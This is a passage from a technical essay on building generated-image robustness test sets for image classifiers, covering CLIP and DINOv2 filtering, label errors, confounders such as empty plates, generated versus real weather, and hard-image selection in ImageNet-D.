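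They set the threshold for each class so that 80 per cent of ImageNet's own validation photographs of that class would pass. Some of the photographs that would fail do have wrong labels. The pass rate for the generated base images was 92.6 per cent, so they were more typical of their classes than real photographs were, as measured by CLIP.

The lower pass rates for shifted images don't show how many discarded images were valid. CLIP can be wrong in both directions, and *Fine-Grained Multi Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (2026) uses these errors to find difficult test images. It searches images with low CLIP similarity for ones where the object is present but hard to see, and images with high similarity for ones where the object is absent.

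A filter that rejects hard-to-see objects is a problem for a robustness test, because snow and fog make objects hard to see. Dünkel and colleagues therefore combined four similarity checks for CNS-Bench:

1. CLIP compares the image with "a picture of a dog".
2. CLIP compares it with "a picture of a dog in heavy snow".
3. CLIP compares it with the unshifted image made from the same starting noise.
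4. DINOv2, a network that learned from images alone, without captions or labels, makes the same comparison.

The filter discards an image if at least two of these similarities are too low. The third and fourth checks can catch a slider that has turned the dog into a snowdrift, even if the words still seem to fit. But these two checks need an unshifted version of the same picture, which a builder has when using sliders or editing photographs but not when generating images from plain prompts.

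### Testing the filters

To compare this filter with CLIP text similarity alone, Dünkel and colleagues generated 24,000 snow and cartoon images. They first removed all images made from any starting noise that gave a poor image without the slider, which left about 17,800. They counted an image as valid without human review if its CLIP similarity was high enough and both DINOv2 (with a classifier trained on top) and at least one of three ordinary classifiers recognised it. Fourteen graduate students labelled the remaining 2,700 or so images as "class", "partly class" (a ladybird without spots, for example) or "not class". Two students labelled each image, and one vote for "not class" made it out-of-class.

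The share of images that neither route confirmed as clearly showing their class rose from 0.4 per cent at slider scale 0.5 to 7.6 per cent at 1.5 and 28.9 per cent at 2.5. Label errors therefore increase with the strength of the shift. Without filtering, measured accuracy would fall as the amount of snow increased, even for a classifier that snow didn't affect.

CLIP alone removed 90 per cent of the out-of-class images, and the four-part filter removed 88 per cent. But CLIP also removed 36 per cent of the valid images, while the four-part filter removed 12 per cent.

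To see how this affects a score, suppose that 100 of 1,000 snowy images are out-of-class, and that a classifier is right on 85 per cent of the base images and 70 per cent (630) of the 900 valid snowy ones. Suppose also that b is zero and that the classifier is right on only half of the valid images that either filter discards, since those tend to be hard.

| Filter | Valid images kept | Out-of-class images kept | Measured accuracy (%) | Measured drop (points) |
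|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 100 | 63.0 | 22.0 |
| CLIP alone | 576 | 10 | 79.9 | 5.1 |
| Four-part | 792 | 12 | 71.6 | 13.4 |
| Perfect | 900 | 0 | 70.0 | 15.0 |

Both filters leave a set that is more than 98 per cent valid, one with 586 images and the other with 804. Checking only the purity of these sets would not reveal that filtering with CLIP alone hides two thirds of the real drop. Dünkel and colleagues saw the same pattern with a ResNet-50. Its accuracy fell too steeply on the unfiltered images and not steeply enough on the CLIP-filtered ones. With the four-part filter, it stayed close to the accuracy on the labelled set.

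The comparison probably makes the four-part filter look somewhat better than it is. The filter consists of CLIP and DINOv2, which also helped to settle about 85 per cent of the reference answers. Students never saw any out-of-class image that both models missed. Dünkel and colleagues also seem to have chosen the thresholds using the same labelled images, which cover only two of the benchmark's 14 shifts.

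Even the better filter may leave out difficult images. The finished benchmark uses only starting noises whose images are valid at every scale, so if a dog becomes unrecognisable at scale 2.5, its unshifted image is removed too. This keeps the comparison between scales fair but makes the whole set easier. A ResNet-50 scored 91 per cent on the benchmark's unshifted images, compared with 74 per cent in the earlier test of learned words, which apparently used no filter. The two tests may have used different classes or versions of the network, so the gap is only a rough guide to the filter's effect.

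### Asking people

Dünkel and colleagues had two people check each of 300 images chosen at random from the finished CNS-Bench set. Three images did not show the class they were labelled with, which gives an estimated label error rate of 1 per cent, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.2 to 3 per cent. Label errors can therefore have changed the scores by no more than about three points on average.

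The error rate may be higher than average at the strongest setting, scale 2.5. A random sample of 300 contains only about 50 images at each of the six scales, so if all three errors came from scale 2.5, the rate there would be 6 per cent. Some of the best models lost only five or six points at that scale, so an error rate that high could matter. A larger sample from scale 2.5 alone would be more useful than another 300 images from the whole set.

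In their study of generated and searched images, Vendrow and colleagues showed the Mechanical Turk workers grids of 48 images and asked them to mark every image that fitted the grid's label. The label described the object in some grids and the shift in others, and five workers marked each grid. The images came from the learned-word generator, Bing and LAION-5B, a large public collection of captioned web images, with ordinary ImageNet photographs as a control.

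Workers found the right object more often in the generated images than in those from Bing. LAION images showed the shift about as well but more often lacked the object. Filtering the generated images with CLIP improved how often workers found both the object and the shift. These results are good evidence that generation can follow a description more reliably than search. But workers may miss an unfamiliar animal, so their answers don't directly measure how often the labels are right. The study also reports objects and shifts separately, so it doesn't give the share of images that show both.

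People judged images much less favourably when a program had searched for classifier failures. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) adapted Stable Diffusion 1.5 to two ImageNet classes, teddy bears and pizzas. They generated pictures that a classifier recognised, then kept altering the starting noise until the classifier gave a different label. Across this and several simpler tasks, 364 people assessed the resulting images, with two people assessing each image. They could choose the intended class, one of the classifier's common answers, another object or no real object.

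| Class | Alterations | Misclassified images | Both people saw a real object | Also confirmed as the intended class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teddy bear | Small | 86 | 79 | 39 |
| Teddy bear | Large | 87 | 82 | 46 |
| Pizza | Small | 71 | 70 | 65 |
| Pizza | Large | 73 | 73 | 63 |

Only about half of the apparent failures on teddy bears were confirmed, compared with about nine in ten for pizzas. For CIFAR-10 classes, 29 of 78 apparent failures were confirmed with small alterations and 37 of 87 with large ones. Images on which the two people disagreed did not count as valid, so the true numbers could be a little higher.

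A search of this kind stops as soon as the classifier changes its answer, whether the classifier is confused about a teddy bear or the image has turned into some other toy. The result therefore doesn't mean that half of all generated teddy bears are wrong. Because of such cases, a collection of misclassified images needs a human check, which Zhang and colleagues gave ImageNet-D.

Automatic checks of whether an image resembles the training data can't replace checking its label. Riccio and Tonella found in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (2022) that such checks don't show whether the label still fits. A good picture of a bull closely resembles ordinary training photographs even if it is labelled as something else.

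### CLIP in the generator, the filter and the test

Many generated test sets use CLIP in the generator, in the filter and as one of the classifiers under test. The generator and the filter each make images that fit CLIP's associations more likely to enter the set. In the extreme case, the filter would discard every image CLIP misclassified, and CLIP would score 100 per cent however weak it was.

Dünkel and colleagues kept ImageNet-trained models out of their filter for this reason, since most of the classifiers they wanted to test were trained on ImageNet. However, they also tested CLIP and DINOv2, which were among the most robust. At the strongest scale, a large CLIP model lost 5 points and a large DINOv2 model lost 6, while a ResNet-50 lost 18.

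It is hard to say how much of this comes from the filter. CLIP also did well on real photographs under natural shifts, where no such filter was used. On the unshifted images, CLIP had no obvious advantage. A mid-sized CLIP model scored 67.7 per cent on ImageNet and 87 per cent on the benchmark's unshifted images, while a ResNet-18 scored 71.5 and 90. But the filter removes more images when the shift is strong, so it would help CLIP most there. I trust the ranking of the ImageNet-trained models against each other more than where CLIP or DINOv2 ranks among them.

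Leaving the filter's own models out of the ranking, or listing them separately, avoids the problem at the last stage. Sampling the images that the filter rejects is a more thorough remedy. In the worked example, CLIP alone rejected 414 images. If people checked 100 of these at random, they would find about 78 valid ones, and the classifier would get about 39 of those right. Scaled up to all 414, that is about 324 valid images and 162 right answers. Adding the 468 right answers on the 576 valid images that the filter kept gives 630 out of 900, which matches the true accuracy of 70 per cent. Because the sample is small, this estimate has a margin of about four points. The builder would also need to check a sample of the kept images to find the few invalid ones.

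Newer generators such as Qwen-Image and FLUX.2 interpret the prompt with vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, instead of CLIP. But Qwen-Image uses a version of Qwen-VL, so filtering its pictures with Qwen-VL and then testing Qwen-VL as a classifier would cause the same problem.

Vision-language models are also promising replacements for CLIP as filters, because a builder can ask them directly whether a picture shows a dog. In *Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026), one model's answers matched people's judgements of whether a generated image showed the right target 98 per cent of the time, though on only 100 images. *GenOlympiad* (2026) reports 95.3 per cent agreement on 365 questions about generated images. However, on 117 questions that required evidence from the picture, agreement was 68.4 per cent when the researchers asked the model directly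 and 91.5 per cent when they added a step to ground its answer in that evidence.

A filter can match human judgements on most images and still fail to remove the out-of-class ones. If 5 per cent of the images are out-of-class, a filter that accepts everything matches human judgements 95 per cent of the time. Builders should report the two rates that Dünkel and colleagues measured: the share of out-of-class images removed and the share of valid images lost.

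### Images with more than one right label

Real reference sets have label errors too. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled ImageNet's validation photographs with seven trained annotators. They found that about 12 per cent of the original labels were wrong, 33.3 per cent of the images showed objects from several classes, and 3.8 per cent showed nothing from any ImageNet class. When a photograph contained several objects, its original label often depended on the search query that had found it.

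ImageNet-C contains the same photographs, so it has these errors too. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original procedure and has similar problems. Learned class words could also inherit errors. The annotators traced one validation photograph labelled as a Saharan horned viper to a wildlife biologist in Utah. It shows a sidewinder, a similar-looking snake. If the training photographs contain the same confusion, a word learned from them may produce images of both snakes.

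In *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026) count an answer for an image with several objects as correct if it matches any valid label. They also treat classes with the same meaning, such as "laptop" and "notebook computer", as interchangeable. On 31,250 relabelled photographs, this changed the accuracy of 13 models by between −0.1 and +10.8 points. EVA-02, the best model on the original labels, stayed at about 90 per cent, while OpenAI's GPT-4o rose from 76.4 to 82.4 per cent.

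Some of the gain comes from having more acceptable answers. But models that relied more on ImageNet's training labels gained less, probably because they had learned some of the labels' mistakes. On the 1,894 photographs where the annotators replaced the original label with a single different one, EVA-02 was right 26.8 per cent of the time and GPT-4o 38.3 per cent. So b can differ considerably between models, and wrong labels can give an advantage to the models trained on them.

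The new labels aren't perfect either. In a follow-up on images where GPT-4o's label differed from theirs, the annotators accepted its label or added it to their own in about half the cases.

Kisel and colleagues count any answer as correct when an image shows no ImageNet object, which amounts to setting b to 1. This has little effect on comparisons between models on one fixed set, but it would distort a drop in accuracy between two sets. In the earlier example, where snow costs five points and the out-of-class share rises from 1 to 15 per cent, the measured accuracies would be 80.2 and 78.8 per cent, hiding most of the drop. Test sets with an intended shift should leave out images that show no ImageNet object.

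A domain shift can make a second label correct. Dünkel and colleagues found that many classifiers failed abruptly at a certain strength of cartoon style, and suggest that the classifiers may have answered "comic book", which is an ImageNet class. It is debatable whether that answer is wrong. Volkov and colleagues had a similar difficulty with toy guns, and introduced a "rendition" tag for toys, drawings and other imitations. Test set builders can use such a tag to report results with and without the disputed images.

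Backgrounds raise the same problem, because ImageNet also has a class for the seashore. If a classifier predicts "seashore" for a generated dog on a beach, counting that as correct hides whether it recognised the dog, while counting it as wrong penalises a correct description. Volkov and colleagues also test models on crops that contain a single labelled object, which makes the correct label clear. But cropping to the dog would remove much of the beach, which is the intended shift. It is probably better to keep the whole picture and count "seashore" predictions separately from other errors.

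## Separating the intended shift from unintended changes

A correctly labelled image that shows the intended shift can still mislead if something else about it has also changed. Vendrow and colleagues found a clear example when they tested an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 on images that Stable Diffusion generated from the prompt "a photo of a plate in the grass". The classifier recognised only 2 per cent of the plates, which on its own would suggest that the grass caused the failures.

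### The plates in the grass

Vendrow and colleagues then generated images of plates with the word that textual inversion had learned from ImageNet photographs. Accuracy was 90 per cent on plates with no requested shift and 75 per cent on plates in grass. This 15-point drop is modest compared with the near-total failure on the first set.

The difference was that plates in ImageNet usually have food on them, while those Stable Diffusion generated were almost always empty, even when the prompt was just "a photo of a plate". To test whether this mattered, the team used the learned word to generate empty plates without asking for grass, and accuracy fell to 6 per cent. They also photographed a real plate with and without food, on a table and in grass. They report that these photographs confirmed that the lack of food was the problem, but they give no accuracy figures for them.

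Searching for real photographs would not have avoided the mistake. When the team searched Bing for plates with utensils, nearly all the plates in the results were empty too.

The empty plates are another case of a generator using its defaults. *Hallucination as an Upper Bound* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a request for a wedding cake may always produce a tall, tiered, white one.

The classifier may not have been wrong about the empty plates. ImageNet takes its classes from WordNet, an English dictionary database, and its "plate" class uses the WordNet sense of a main course served on a plate. By that definition, an image of an empty plate does not belong to the class. Most people would still call it a plate, so a developer might want to fix the failure, but the fix would be unrelated to grass.

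Plain prompts also gave low accuracy on plates for every shift Vendrow and colleagues requested. A test-set builder testing each shift in turn would have recorded a separate failure for each one, although most of these failures had the same cause.

### Subtracting base images from the same source

The obvious control is to generate plates without grass in the same way and measure accuracy on those too. Write A(photo) and A(photo, s) for accuracy on real photographs without and with a shift s, and A(made) and A(made, s) for the same two accuracies on generated or searched images. Comparing ordinary photographs with shifted generated images would add the source effect to the drop, so the builder measures A(made) − A(made, s) instead. This equals the drop on real photographs, A(photo) − A(photo, s), only if

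A(photo) − A(made) = A(photo, s) − A(made, s)

The source effect has to be the same size with the shift as without it. The table uses invented percentages to show one case where this holds and three where it doesn't.

| Case | Photographs, base → snow | Generated, base → snow | True drop | Drop without base images | Drop with base images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant source effect | 80 → 70 | 72 → 62 | 10 | 18 | 10 |
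| Floor | 80 → 60 | 8 → 3 | 20 | 77 | 5 |
| Ceiling | 80 → 65 | 98 → 94 | 15 | −14 | 4 |
| Confounder arrives with the snow | 80 → 70 | 72 → 50 | 10 | 30 | 22 |

In the first row, the generator draws slightly odd objects whether or not there is snow, and subtraction removes the effect completely. In the second, the classifier fails on nearly all the generated objects before any snow appears, so its accuracy can't fall much further when snow is added. In the third, the generated objects are so easy that the classifier can still recognise them in snow. In the last, the generator might draw animals further away whenever the prompt mentions snow. The base images don't have this flaw, so subtraction can't remove it.

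The scores for plates are near the bottom of the scale. If Stable Diffusion's ordinary plates also scored about 6 per cent, subtraction would give a drop of 4 points for grass, compared with 15 for plates with food.

Comparing odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, can help near a floor or ceiling. For plates with food, grass reduced the odds from 9 to 3. A drop in accuracy from 6 to 2 per cent also cuts the odds roughly threefold, from 0.064 to 0.020. The close match may be luck, since the 6 and the 2 per cent come from different ways of generating a single class, and a shift need not divide the odds by a constant. But when a drop looks very different in accuracy than in odds, the builder should suspect a floor or ceiling.

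Subtraction can also fail when accuracy is in the middle of its range. In *OOD-CV*, Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2021) tested a ResNet-50 on real photographs of ten kinds of rigid object, including cars and motorbikes. Unfamiliar weather lowered accuracy by 16 points on otherwise ordinary photographs, from 85.2 to 69.2 per cent, but by 24 points when the objects were also in unfamiliar poses, from 73.8 to 49.8 per cent.

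If a generator drew every car in an unfamiliar pose, in both the base images and the snowy ones, subtracting accuracies would still overstate the effect of the weather by half. Comparing odds is somewhat more accurate. Subtracting 16 points from 73.8 predicts 57.8 per cent for the two shifts together, while applying the weather's effect as a change in odds predicts 52.4. For weather combined with unfamiliar object shapes, subtraction predicts 57.2 per cent and the odds method predicts 51.6, and the measured accuracy was 51.2.

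### Finding changes that came with the shift

Some confounders appear only with the shift, so the builder has to look for them in the shifted images, not the base images. In an example from *Addressing Text Embedding Leakage in Diffusion-based Image Editing* (2024), an instruction to turn a red bell pepper into a golden apple also turned a green pepper elsewhere in the picture golden. A test of whether a classifier recognises the apple would then include a second, unrequested change.

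A program can catch errors of this kind. *Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) uses current editors, including FLUX.2 and Gemini Image, and checks every edit in three steps:

1. A detector finds the object named in the instruction.
2. A second model traces its outline.
3. The program compares colours, edges and local structure before and after, and requires enough change inside the outline and very little outside it.

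This would reject the golden pepper. It would not detect an unwanted change inside the outline, and it does not work for snow or fog, which are supposed to alter the whole picture.

For those shifts, the builder can list features likely to affect the classifier, such as the object's size, how much of it is visible, the viewpoint and whether people are present. Someone then records these features in random samples of base and shifted images. If 10 per cent of the dogs in the base images are partly hidden and 40 per cent of those in the snowy images are, occlusion is probably a confounder.

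The next step is to vary the suspected confounder and the shift separately, as Vendrow and colleagues did with food and grass in their real photographs. Comparing results on four sets of images (food or no food, grass or no grass) shows how much each change hurts performance on its own and whether each makes the other's effect worse. This only works for confounders someone has thought of. Vendrow and colleagues could test for emptiness because it was easy to see once they compared the generated plates with ImageNet's.

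Some changes that accompany the intended shift belong in the test. Snow hides parts of real dogs too, so a test meant to predict accuracy on winter photographs should include partly hidden dogs in about the same proportion as those photographs. But to support a claim that the classifier is sensitive to the look of snow, the test has to keep the visible portion of the dogs constant.

### How far base images already differ from photographs

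Source effects are large enough to matter even when the generated pictures look realistic. When Dünkel and colleagues tested learned words, a ResNet-50 correctly classified 68 per cent of unshifted images with plain prompts and 74 per cent with learned words. The learned words also reduced the FID, a measure of distance to ImageNet, from 33.8 to 27.1.

The ResNet-50 in the project's main benchmark scores 80.2 per cent on ImageNet's validation photographs. Relative to that score, the source effect was about 12 points for plain prompts and 6 for learned words. The same network scored 91 per cent on the finished benchmark's filtered base images, a source effect of about −11 points. The project's generated images were therefore harder than ImageNet at one stage and easier at another.

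These comparisons are rough because the ImageNet score covers 1,000 classes and the generated images cover only 100. Dünkel and colleagues found that accuracy on unshifted images was higher for their 100 classes than for all 1,000, though the drops under snow and cartoon style were similar for both sets of classes. The choice of classes must account for part of the −11 points, and the filter probably accounts for much of the rest.

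The source effect also differs between models, as the figures from Dünkel and colleagues show.

| Model | ImageNet photographs (%) | Generated base images (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ResNet-50 version | 55.0 | 81 | +26 |
| ResNet-34 | 76.4 | 91 | +15 |
| ResNet-50 | 80.2 | 91 | +11 |
| ConvNeXt-B | 83.8 | 93 | +9 |
| DINOv2, largest version | 86.6 | 91 | +4 |

Across models in the benchmark, accuracy ranges from 55 to 87 per cent on the photographs and from 81 to 94 per cent on the generated base images. Models that differ widely on photographs score nearly the same on generated images, where most are close to the maximum. Adding weather to the base images may therefore lower accuracy less than the same weather would in photographs, where accuracy starts lower.

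Newer generators may make this worse. *When Pretty Isn't Useful* (2026) reports results for ResNet-50 classifiers, each trained on images from one generator and tested on new images from that generator and on real photographs. With Stable Diffusion 1.5, accuracy was 79.6 per cent on generated images and 45.5 per cent on photographs. With Flux-dev, the figures were 95.5 and 19.3 per cent, and with Qwen, 97.9 and 9.9 per cent. The researchers infer that the classes are easier to tell apart in generated images.

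That is indirect evidence about classifiers trained on photographs, because classifiers trained on generated images could have learned a generator's style along with its objects. The trend isn't perfectly regular either, since the large version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 gave 77.6 per cent on its own images, slightly less than version 1.5. But the CIFAR-10 classifiers were trained on real pictures, and their high scores on *GenSyn10* also suggest that modern generated images are easy to classify.

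### Generated weather and photographs of weather

Generated weather images can be compared with the real photographs in OOD-CV. Zhao and colleagues searched the internet for object names combined with descriptive words, then discarded photographs that differed from the training images in more than one respect. For unusual textures and surroundings, they used searches such as "car+hotdog" and "motorbike+batman". At least two other annotators verified each annotation, and the work took more than 650 hours for 2,632 photographs.

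Dünkel and colleagues trained snow, rain and fog sliders for the same ten kinds of object. They also trained a ResNet-50 on OOD-CV's training photographs and tested it on generated images with slider scales from 0 to 3. Accuracy stayed around 95 per cent up to scale 1.5 and started to fall at scale 2. Fog lowered it most, but accuracy was always higher than on the real weather photographs.

On those photographs, the classifier correctly classified 70.3 per cent of 273 snow scenes, 66.2 per cent of 74 rain scenes and 62.5 per cent of 24 fog scenes. Fog was the hardest condition in both sets, but the sets could agree on this by chance, because with only 24 fog photographs the 95 per cent margin of error is about 19 points either way.

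Dünkel and colleagues suggest that the photographs are harder because they present difficulties besides weather, such as poor image quality, small image size and noise. Their examples include one weather photograph in which the object is only partly visible and another in which something blocks part of it. The results for combined shifts make this explanation plausible, since unfamiliar poses and weather together lowered performance more than the two separate drops would suggest.

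The opposite explanation is that the generated weather is too mild or too clean. In the user study for CNS-Bench, people could clearly identify the shift in only about half of the images at scale 1.5. If the OOD-CV sliders behave similarly, accuracy may have stayed flat up to that point because the weather was barely visible. The sliders also take effect after the generator has begun to form the layout, so they may seldom bury a car in snow or reduce it to a dim shape in the distance.

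The generated weather also seems unusually clear-cut. Dünkel and colleagues used CLIP to sort the weather photographs into snow, rain and fog, and it left 129 of the 500 as "unknown". The same method sorted their generated images with close to 100 per cent accuracy. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the generator's text encoder belongs to the CLIP family, so the generated images may match CLIP's associations and be easier for it to classify.

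Comparing the generated images only with weather photographs omits the baseline of real photographs without a shift. Zhao and colleagues' ResNet-50 scored 85.2 per cent on that baseline, about 10 points below the 95 per cent on generated images with little or no weather. So about 10 of the roughly 27 points between those generated images and the weather photographs come from the image source and are present even in ordinary conditions. The two teams trained their networks separately, but the comparison is reasonable because the networks scored almost the same on the weather photographs (69.2 and 68.4 per cent).

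OOD-CV's ordinary test photographs come from the same two collections as its training photographs, while its weather scenes come from internet searches. The set has no clear-weather photographs from those searches, so the 16-point drop on weather scenes includes any effect of the change in source.

The photographs with unfamiliar surroundings give a rough upper limit on the accuracy lost by using searched images. They also came from searches, and accuracy on them was only 6.5 points lower than on the ordinary photographs. If strange surroundings don't make objects easier to recognise, and if both kinds of search have a similar source effect, then searching accounts for at most 6.5 points of the drop on the weather photographs. At least 9.5 points are then due to the weather and anything else peculiar to those photographs. The near-zero drop on generated images up to scale 1.5 is still smaller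 than that.

Both explanations are probably partly right. They overlap because Dünkel and colleagues regard the small, noisy and half-hidden objects in the photographs as contamination, while a critic would say the generated images lack these objects. Leaving them out makes sense for isolating the effect of snow, but it is a mistake for predicting accuracy on photographs taken in snow.

Photographing the same objects with fixed cameras, in clear weather and in snow, would largely settle the question. If accuracy fell by only a few points in snow, the other difficulties in OOD-CV would explain most of the drop on its weather images. If accuracy fell by 16 points in weather that people judged no heavier than in the generated images, the generated weather would be too easy. Without matched pairs, someone building a test set would need about 500 photographs of each kind of weather to measure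 accuracy to within four points.

An easier test would be to shrink, crop and add noise to the generated images until they matched the photographs in size, framing and noise, then test the classifier again. People could also rate how heavy the weather is and how visible the object is in both sets, so that the comparison uses images with similar ratings. If accuracy on the generated images then fell to about 68 per cent, Dünkel and colleagues' explanation would look much stronger.

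*Counterfactual Stress Testing for Image Classification Models* (2026) makes this kind of comparison for chest X-rays and mammograms, using generated images and matched real shifts. The generated images reproduced the direction and relative size of the real performance changes more consistently than standard corruptions did. The researchers recommend the generated images for comparing models but don't treat the scores as exact predictions.

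### Colour filters and cartoon searches

Searched images also need base images for comparison, but CIFAR-10-Warehouse has them for only one of its shifts. Sun and colleagues set a colour filter when collecting all 143 searched sets, so there is no unfiltered Google set to compare with Google's red objects. Comparing the red objects with CIFAR-10 itself would change the source as well as the colour.

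The cartoon searches are better controlled because Sun and colleagues searched four engines for the same class names and colours with and without the word "cartoon". The table shows the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained on one set of generated images. The last column gives the drop in accuracy for a network trained on four sets, two of which contained cartoons.

| Search engine | Without "cartoon" (%) | With "cartoon" (%) | Drop (points) | Drop after training on cartoons too (points) |
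|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 78 | 49 | 29 | 5 |
| Bing | 85 | 48 | 37 | 18 |
| Baidu | 70 | 40 | 30 | 16 |
| 360 | 72 | 41 | 31 | 13 |

Using the same search engine for both sets greatly changes the measured drop. The first network's score falls by 30 points when both sets come from Baidu. It scored 91 per cent on images from Pexels, so comparing those with Baidu's cartoons would suggest a drop of 51 points.

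Subtraction is still only approximate here because the source effect varies. Bing's images were about 8 points easier than Google's when the search query didn't include the word "cartoon", and about a point harder when it did. This may be because the two engines return different kinds of cartoon.

The word "cartoon" also changes more than the drawing style. A cartoon deer may stand on two legs, wear clothes or have an enormous head. Dünkel and colleagues similarly criticize ImageNet-R because its renditions often change an object's shape and the viewpoint along with the style. Their cartoon slider keeps the layout of each picture roughly fixed, so it comes closer to testing style alone. A low score on cartoons found by search shows that a classifier does badly on the cartoons people post, which may be all the test set's builder wants to know.

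A builder who uses a colour filter to start a new collection should also run every search without the filter, on the same engine and the same day. The unfiltered results provide a baseline for comparison, but the filter may also change which kinds of truck appear. If people sort the trucks in both sets by kind, the builder can reweight the accuracy on red trucks to match the mix of kinds in the unfiltered search.

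For example, a classifier might recognise 60 per cent of fire engines and 85 per cent of other trucks, whatever their colour. If fire engines make up a tenth of the unfiltered results and six tenths of the results filtered for red, accuracy falls from 82.5 to 70 per cent. Recalculating with the unfiltered proportions brings it back to 82.5 per cent, so the whole drop came from the larger share of fire engines.

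Recolouring the photographs is a more direct check because it leaves the trucks and their surroundings otherwise unchanged. If accuracy on the red trucks stays low after the builder turns them blue, redness is unlikely to be the cause. Blue fire engines are unusual, which may itself affect accuracy, so it also helps to convert both sets to greyscale and check whether the gap remains.

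## Selecting hard images and searching for failures

Generated images are often easier to classify than photographs, so someone who wants a difficult test set may keep only the images that models get wrong. This is called hard-image selection, and the models used to select the images are called surrogate models. Zhang and colleagues built ImageNet-D this way, and one ImageNet-trained classifier scored 60 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

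### Building ImageNet-D

Zhang and colleagues took the 113 object classes that ImageNet and ObjectNet share and paired each with 468 backgrounds, 47 textures and 32 materials, one at a time, for a total of 61,811 combinations. They generated the images with Stable Diffusion 2.1 from plain prompts such as "a knitted backpack" or "a backpack made of leather".

They then ran four surrogate models (three versions of CLIP and an ordinary ResNet-50) and kept an image only if all four misclassified it. After people removed the bad images, 4,835 remained: 3,764 with varied backgrounds, 498 with varied textures and 573 with varied materials. Zhang and colleagues don't give the size of the original pool, but they later trained a network on 111,098 generated images that the surrogates had classified correctly, which suggests that the final set is at most about 4 per cent of what they generated.

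Graduate students checked the images first, and Mechanical Turk workers then checked a sample. The workers said whether they could recognise the object and whether it could be used as that object. A strange-looking chair would still count if someone could sit on it. Each task of up to 20 images included one obvious example, one image of something else and two repeated images. The team discarded the answers of anyone who got these wrong or contradicted themselves. The remaining 679 workers reached 91.09 per cent agreement.

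Label errors can't explain the low scores on ImageNet-D. A ResNet-101 scored 12.64 per cent, and even if 9 per cent of the labels are wrong, its accuracy on the correctly labelled images is at most 14 per cent. ImageNet-D is therefore good evidence that classifiers fail on thousands of generated pictures that people can recognise. For example, CLIP labelled a plunger on a badminton court as a tennis racket.

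### What the 60-point drop measures

| Model | ImageNet (%) | ImageNet-D (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, trained on ImageNet | 72.1 | 12.0 | 60.1 |
| ResNet-101 | 67.7 | 12.6 | 55.0 |
| VGG19 | 62.8 | 10.3 | 52.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 68.0 | 21.9 | 46.1 |

Zhang and colleagues also tested one model, CLIP ViT-L/14, on the whole pool before selection. It scored 95.8 per cent on the background images, 94.0 on the textures and 93.8 on the materials, compared with 74.6 on ImageNet. Its accuracy was about 20 points higher on the generated images than on photographs. This suggests that unusual backgrounds, textures and materials alone don't explain the drop of about 50 points in the scores above.

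CLIP ViT-L/14 was also one of the surrogates, so it must score zero on the selected images. Its accuracy fell from about 95 per cent to zero entirely because of selection, since the generator and the prompts did not change.

There are no pool scores for the other models in the table, so nobody can divide their drops in the same way. Some may have done much worse than CLIP on the pool. Write s for the share of the pool that the builder keeps, and A_sel and A_rest for a model's accuracy on the kept images and on the others. Then

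A_pool = s · A_sel + (1 − s) · A_rest

If 4 per cent of the generated images are kept (s) and a model's accuracy on them is 12 per cent (A_sel), its accuracy on all the generated images (A_pool) could be anything from 0.5 to 96.5 per cent. A model's score on ImageNet-D is therefore almost no guide to how often it fails on all the images generated to build the test set.

As a control, Zhang and colleagues applied the same selection to ordinary ImageNet photographs, keeping those that all the surrogates misclassified, and tested models that had played no part in the selection. CLIP ViT-B/16 scored 11.09 per cent on these photographs, 57 points below its score on the full set. Selection can therefore produce a larger drop than the 46 points on ImageNet-D, even without domain shift.

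The control doesn't show that the generated failures are milder than the real ones, because the two sets had different label checks. Volkov and colleagues put the share of wrong labels in ImageNet's original validation set at about 12 per cent, and CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified only about 25 per cent of the photographs. Mislabelled photographs could therefore make up a large part of those that all four surrogates missed.

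### Why the failures transfer to other models

Zhang and colleagues instead take the control as evidence that generated images are as good as photographs at revealing failures that models share. They also varied the number of surrogates from one to eight and found that the accuracy of models not used for selection kept falling as surrogates were added, though more slowly after four. Selection would not have lowered these models' scores if their errors were unrelated to those of the surrogates.

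This is a good reply to the objection that ImageNet-D contains only the quirks of four particular networks, but it doesn't show how common the failures are. Suppose every model correctly classifies the same 95,000 images in a pool of 100,000. On the other 5,000, each model is right 20 per cent of the time, independently of the others. Four surrogates will all fail on 0.8⁴ × 5,000 = 2,048 images. A new model will score 20 per cent on those, so most of the failures transfer, but it will still be right on 96 per cent of the pool.

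Such a set can still be useful, as long as nobody reads the score as a failure rate. *ImageNet-A* is an older collection of 7,500 real photographs chosen because classifiers failed on them. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) argues that this kind of filtering removes images that a model can classify correctly using a simple spurious cue, such as a typical background. The remaining images show how models perform without those cues, and they leave room for better models to improve.

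ImageNet-D can also show that a remedy doesn't work on hard images. Zhang and colleagues tested four training methods that make a ResNet-50 more robust to the corruptions in ImageNet-C. The ordinary ResNet-50 scored 10.2 per cent on ImageNet-D, and the networks trained with the four methods scored between 8.8 and 10.1. Selection should have hurt the ordinary network most, because it most resembles the surrogate ResNet-50. The results are therefore fair evidence that the methods don't help on these images, though they might still help on the 96 per cent of the pool that wasn't selected.

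### Choosing between two answers

Zhang and colleagues also tested vision-language models. MiniGPT-4 scored 71.96 per cent and LLaVa 49.65 per cent, much higher than the classifiers, but on an easier task. Free-form answers are hard to mark, so the researchers had each model choose between the correct class and one wrong class, where guessing would score 50 per cent.

LLaVa therefore did no better than a coin toss. Suppose a model can identify the right answer for a share k of the images and picks at random on the rest. Its score is k + (1 − k)/2, so k is twice the score minus one. For MiniGPT-4, k falls from 78 per cent on ImageNet to 44 per cent on ImageNet-D, a drop of 34 points, compared with the reported 17-point drop in score.

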